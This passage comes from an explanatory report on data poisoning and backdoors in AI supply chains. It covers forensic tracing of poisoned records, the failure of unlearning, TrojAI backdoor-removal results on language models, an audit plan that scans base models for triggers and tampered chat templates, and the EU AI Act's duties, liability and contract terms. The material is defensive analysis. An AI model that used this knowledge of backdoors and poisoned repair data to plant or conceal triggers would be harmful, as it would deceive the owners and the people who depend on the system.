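When an audit finds a bias, the owner needs to know which records caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) starts from one known error and repeatedly sets aside groups of training records that didn't contribute to it. Across attacks on image and malware classifiers, this method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records, and at least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned.

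No such method can flag a record that is missing, so it wouldn't find the 50 harbour collisions that the contractor withheld.

While the investigation continues, the owner can return to an earlier version of the model. This works quickly if the tampering began on a known date and the owner kept a version from before it. But a slow attack may have affected every version still on file, and an old alert-ranking model won't detect new malware. The owner also has to stop scheduled retraining, or the next version will learn the same bias from the same records.

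### How often repair fails

The surest repair is to correct the records and retrain from scratch, without reusing any base model that might be compromised. This may take hours for the city's ranking, but for a large language model it can cost more than the owner can afford.

The voting systems described earlier reduce this work, because the owner needs to retrain only the models that used a bad record. If 50 false records were scattered at random among 101 models, about 40 models would need retraining. With 500 false records, nearly all of them would.

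Approximate unlearning is meant to make a finished model forget particular records without full retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several such methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning even with a fairly large computing budget. Hershkovitz describes unlearning, pruning and the tracing of attacks as immature and costly. Unlearning also cannot fix the harbour bias, because the model needs to learn the missing records.

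TrojAI tested whether teams could remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. It scored them by

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

The best entry on language models scored 0.52. This score overstates how well the repair worked, because clean models automatically got full marks for the first factor. The published averages imply that about 43% of the test models were clean, so a program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. After the best entry's repairs, triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Another entry cut the models' average score on a general-knowledge test to 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and triggers still worked 58% of the time.

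Repair went much better on image classifiers. One method scored at least 0.94 by correcting a model's activations as it ran, using 300 reference images. In a separate test, replacing five of those images with poisoned ones raised the attack's success rate from 18% to 26%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 97%. Poisoned reference data is therefore a risk for repair as well as for testing.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody has worked out how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. An owner who repairs a model without fully retraining it should still treat it as suspect and retest it on cases the repair didn't use.

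### An audit plan for the two systems

Each step below addresses a different failure.

| System | Step | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Match collision records against ambulance logs every month, by district | Withheld collisions, and serious ones coded as minor | Collisions that neither source recorded |
| City | Test each district on a trusted reference set | A doubled miss rate in any district | Bias in a smaller group, such as wet nights |
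| City | Change only the district in real incidents, for every new version | A direct penalty on one district | Bias through lorries, fog or another related feature |
| City | Run each new version alongside the old one | A sudden drop in one district's ranking | Gradual change, or a bias both versions share |
| Alerts | Stage attacks on clients' networks, including theft with ordinary tools | Known techniques that the model ranks too low | Techniques nobody thought to stage |
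| Alerts | Retrain without some clients' records | One client's excessive influence on the ranking | The same false data from many clients |
| Assistant | Compare the chat template and model design with the publisher's originals | Hidden instructions, altered components | Anything already in the originals |
| Assistant | Scan the base model for triggers | Many fixed triggers with a known type of effect | Triggers based on meaning, silent bias |
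| Assistant | Log which documents each answer used | Labels that a false report may have corrupted | Reports that nobody identifies as false |

The city should begin with the ambulance logs. The harbour has 100 serious collisions a year, so collecting 176 for the reference set would take almost two years. Half of the harbour's serious collisions are missing from the platform, so comparing its records with the ambulance logs each month could reveal the first gaps within weeks. The city could then restore the missing records and have the vendor retrain the model before the reference set was complete.

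The security provider should begin with staged attacks, because they produce the labels that its records lack. If it stages the theft with the backup tool and the alert ranks low, analysts can start by checking that tool's training records. They should also look for real thefts among the old alerts about the tool, because retraining the model won't reopen alerts that nobody read.

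## Who must check, who must tell and who answers for harm

When someone discovers the harbour's missing collisions, every organisation in the chain can blame another. The contractor's managers didn't know about the camera setting, the vendor trained on the data it received, and the city bought a model that met the limit in its contract.

### Why responsibility thins out

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that usually nobody controls an algorithmic supply chain as a whole. Each organisation runs its own part and generally knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom they deal with in turn, but little beyond that. The paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon". It makes risk assessment difficult, because an assessor needs to know both how a model was built and how people will use it, and often no organisation knows both.

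Contracts add to the problem. Large providers of AI services tend to offer customers standard, non-negotiable terms. They reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and they disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it. They can do this because each customer depends on them far more than they depend on any one customer.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. Participants accepted that AI could do harm, but almost always saw it as a problem for someone elsewhere in the chain. One engineer, who built translation demos from open-source parts, didn't take full responsibility for those parts and expected the client to deal with biased output. A student working on cancer detection didn't know how X-ray machines had produced his data, so he couldn't judge its limits.

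The interviews were about harm in general, not poisoning, and they can't show how often a problem goes undetected. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 paper, notes that researchers have documented few of the relationships between organisations in these chains.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In the harbour case, the contractor controlled the cameras and the vendor could have reported its results by district. The city could have prevented the harm most easily, by checking the ambulance log, so it would bear some responsibility even though it didn't cause the gap. The proposal doesn't assign weights to the four factors, so a court or contract would still have to set each party's share.

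### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market. It places fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The duties on training data and poisoning apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 10 requires providers to document where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. They must look for gaps and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must be sufficiently representative, as complete and free of errors as possible, and suited to the place where the system will operate. A vendor that never examined the harbour data separately would struggle to show that it met these requirements, but even a vendor that did would have found 950 plausible records and might in good faith have judged them complete.

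Article 15 requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and on pre-trained components. It calls attacks on pre-trained components "model poisoning", so the term covers a tampered base model even if the attacker altered its training data rather than its parameters. Neither article states how much poisoning a system must withstand.

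The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of what counts as high-risk. The emergency-dispatch row below comes from the Act's own list.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts signals | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic but doesn't change signals | No | Traffic control works without it |
| Detects heavy loads on weak bridges | Yes | Helps prevent collapse |
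| Forecasts energy demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts imbalances in the power grid, with human supervision | No | No direct link to harm |
| Sets priorities for emergency crews | Yes | The Act lists emergency dispatch separately |
| Watches a grid's networks for cyberattacks | No | Used only for cybersecurity |

The city's ranking is probably high-risk because dispatchers use it to respond to serious collisions, but it might not be if it were used only to schedule road repairs. The grid-imbalance example is harder to defend. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability, yet the provider would have no duty under Article 15 to guard against backdoors like the one Chen and colleagues designed for energy forecasts.

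These examples could change because they refer to draft guidelines and the EU has revised the definition of a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, software used only for efficiency or convenience isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### Later dates and old systems

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the table, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

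A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that introduced its ranking in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without these duties. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether routine retraining counts as a design change, so a vendor could argue that new data leaves the design as it was.

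### The suppliers behind the provider

Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies it with AI models, tools, services, components or processes. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models.

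Article 25 doesn't mention data, so a sensor contractor could argue that it isn't covered. In the harbour example, the contractor also works for the city and may never have signed anything with the vendor. The city would have to cover the contractor's duties in its own contracts.

When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known failures and allow targeted testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be made high-risk. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act for making downstream companies answer for development work they couldn't inspect. The new rule helps these companies only if the original provider hasn't opted out.

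The Act also requires deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents, and providers to report them to the authorities. A provider that finds its system breaks the rules must inform deployers. But someone first has to connect the harm with the model, which is difficult when a slow response to one collision looks like bad luck. The regional road authority might not be told at all, because it trained its own model on the city's published rankings and isn't a deployer of the vendor's system.

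### Why security models mostly escape

Under Recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components of critical infrastructure. The provider of an alert-ranking model therefore has no duties under Articles 10 and 15, even if the model protects a power grid and intruders generate some of its training data. The exclusion fits the category's aim of preventing direct physical harm, but an attacker who gets past a poisoned detector may go on to cause such harm.

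Recitals guide the reading of a law but aren't rules themselves. The word "solely" also matters, because a model that both detects intruders and shuts down pumps might well be high-risk.

Security software could also be high-risk as part of a regulated product. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission once interpreted the Act this way for wireless devices. The Omnibus now excludes products that need an outside assessment only for risks other than health and safety, which probably removes most of these cases.

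Under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, the security provider must manage supplier risks and report significant incidents. NIS2 sets no specific rules for training data.

### Who pays an injured person

The EU's revised product liability directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must generally show that a defect caused the injury. Courts can presume this in some complex cases.

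Silent bias makes causation hard to prove. If a model's miss rate rises from e₀ to e₁, and the bias only adds misses, the chance that the bias caused any particular miss is

(e₁ − e₀)/e₁

At the harbour, the rate of missed collisions rose from 10% to 20%, so there is a 50% chance that the bias caused any given miss. Ten of the 20 missed collisions would have been missed anyway, and nobody can tell which ten. A court that asks whether the bias "more likely than not" caused the delay would have no clear answer. If the rate had risen only to 15%, the chance would be a third. The injured person would also have to show that a faster response would have helped.

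### The voluntary route

Guidance from governments and standards bodies covers some of what the Act leaves out, including security models, but it binds suppliers only if a contract or another law adopts it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise buyers to write security requirements and each party's responsibilities into contracts, and to make sure direct and indirect suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them. In December 2025, US, Australian and other agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and traffic signals. The principles focus on what happens when a model is wrong. The agencies advise operators to ask vendors how their products use AI, keep people responsible for safety decisions and have a way to keep running without the model.

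NIST has been working since August 2025 on sets of security controls for AI, adapted from its existing catalogue for government computer systems. One set is for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models, which would suit both the city's vendor and the security provider. The European standards body ETSI has a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, which divides requirements among developers, system operators and "data custodians". That division makes the standard easier to apply to a sensor contractor than guidance written mainly for model developers.

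A city could use the operational-technology principles to plan for failures and cite the ETSI standard in its contracts. Neither the principles nor the standard would give the city a right to see the contractor's camera settings, so the contract would need to grant that right.

### Contract terms that answer the known gaps

The terms below use invented time limits, which a buyer would need to adapt.

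| Gap | Contract term | Likely objection | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camera setting changes and nobody downstream knows | Notice of changes to data sources, settings and labelling rules, plus an automatic log | Trade secrets | The log shows what changed and when, but not the software behind it |
| The vendor switches base models | 30 days' notice and a trial alongside the old version | Delays to urgent fixes | Security fixes go in at once, with notice the same day |
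| Nobody sees both the raw data and the outcomes | Audit access to settings, sample records and results by district | Trade secrets, privacy | An independent auditor works on the supplier's premises and reports only the findings |
| Warnings stop after one or two steps | Notice to all known downstream users within three days of a reasonable suspicion | False alarms, damage to reputation | The notice gives affected versions and dates, and doesn't admit fault |
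| The buyer can't return to an earlier model | The right to use approved earlier versions for a year | Storage and support costs | The supplier keeps two versions and the buyer pays for any more |

A promise to report changes wouldn't have helped at the harbour, because the contractor's managers didn't know of any. An automatic log records changes whether or not the managers know about them, but someone at the city has to read it.

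Incident notices should go directly to everyone affected. Suppose a warning passes from the contractor to the platform, the vendor, the city and then the road authority. If each handover takes three days, the warning takes 12 days to reach the authority, and if each organisation passes it on 90% of the time, it arrives only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If suppliers don't want to reveal their customer lists, a third party could hold the addresses and send the notices. The city should also post a warning wherever it publishes its rankings, since it may not know who uses them.

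The security provider should warn all 40 clients privately and say which alerts to recheck, without naming the client where the problem began. If it announced publicly that its model underrates alerts about a certain backup tool, intruders would learn which tool to use.

The right to roll back depends on who holds the model. A vendor that downloaded its base model can keep a fixed copy, but one that rents access through a cloud service may be unable to promise a rollback, because the service can withdraw the old version. Few cities could negotiate different terms with a large AI company, but they can choose a vendor that keeps its own copy, or buy jointly with other cities.

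### What suppliers can reasonably refuse

Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing raw records. Ambulance logs contain health data, which EU law protects strictly. The Omnibus lets organisations process such data to detect bias when other data isn't sufficient, but forbids them from passing it to others under that exception. The ambulance service could instead give the city a monthly count of serious collisions in each district, which would be enough to reveal the harbour's gap without releasing patient records.

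Protecting trade secrets justifies limiting who sees a model's parameters or the full list of its data sources, but it is a weaker reason to withhold results by district, which reveal little about how the vendor built the model. Some base-model developers may refuse to name their data sources even to an auditor. The vendor can then choose another model or tell the city that it couldn't check those sources.

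Cost matters most to small suppliers, so a city that demands every term from every supplier may attract only large bidders. It could require all the terms only from suppliers that can change the ranking, such as the contractor and the vendor, and ask the others only for incident notices. It could also pay for audits itself, since suppliers would probably add the cost to their prices anyway.

Penalties need care, because they can discourage a supplier from reporting its own mistakes. Suppose a contractor that reports missing records pays R, while one that hides them pays H if the city finds out, which happens with probability q. On cost alone, the contractor will report only if

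R < qH

If the penalty for hiding a gap in the records is €100,000 and the city finds one hidden gap in five, the penalty for a reported gap must be below €20,000 for the contractor to do better by reporting it. If monthly ambulance counts raised the chance of discovery to 80%, the penalty for a reported gap could be anything below €80,000.
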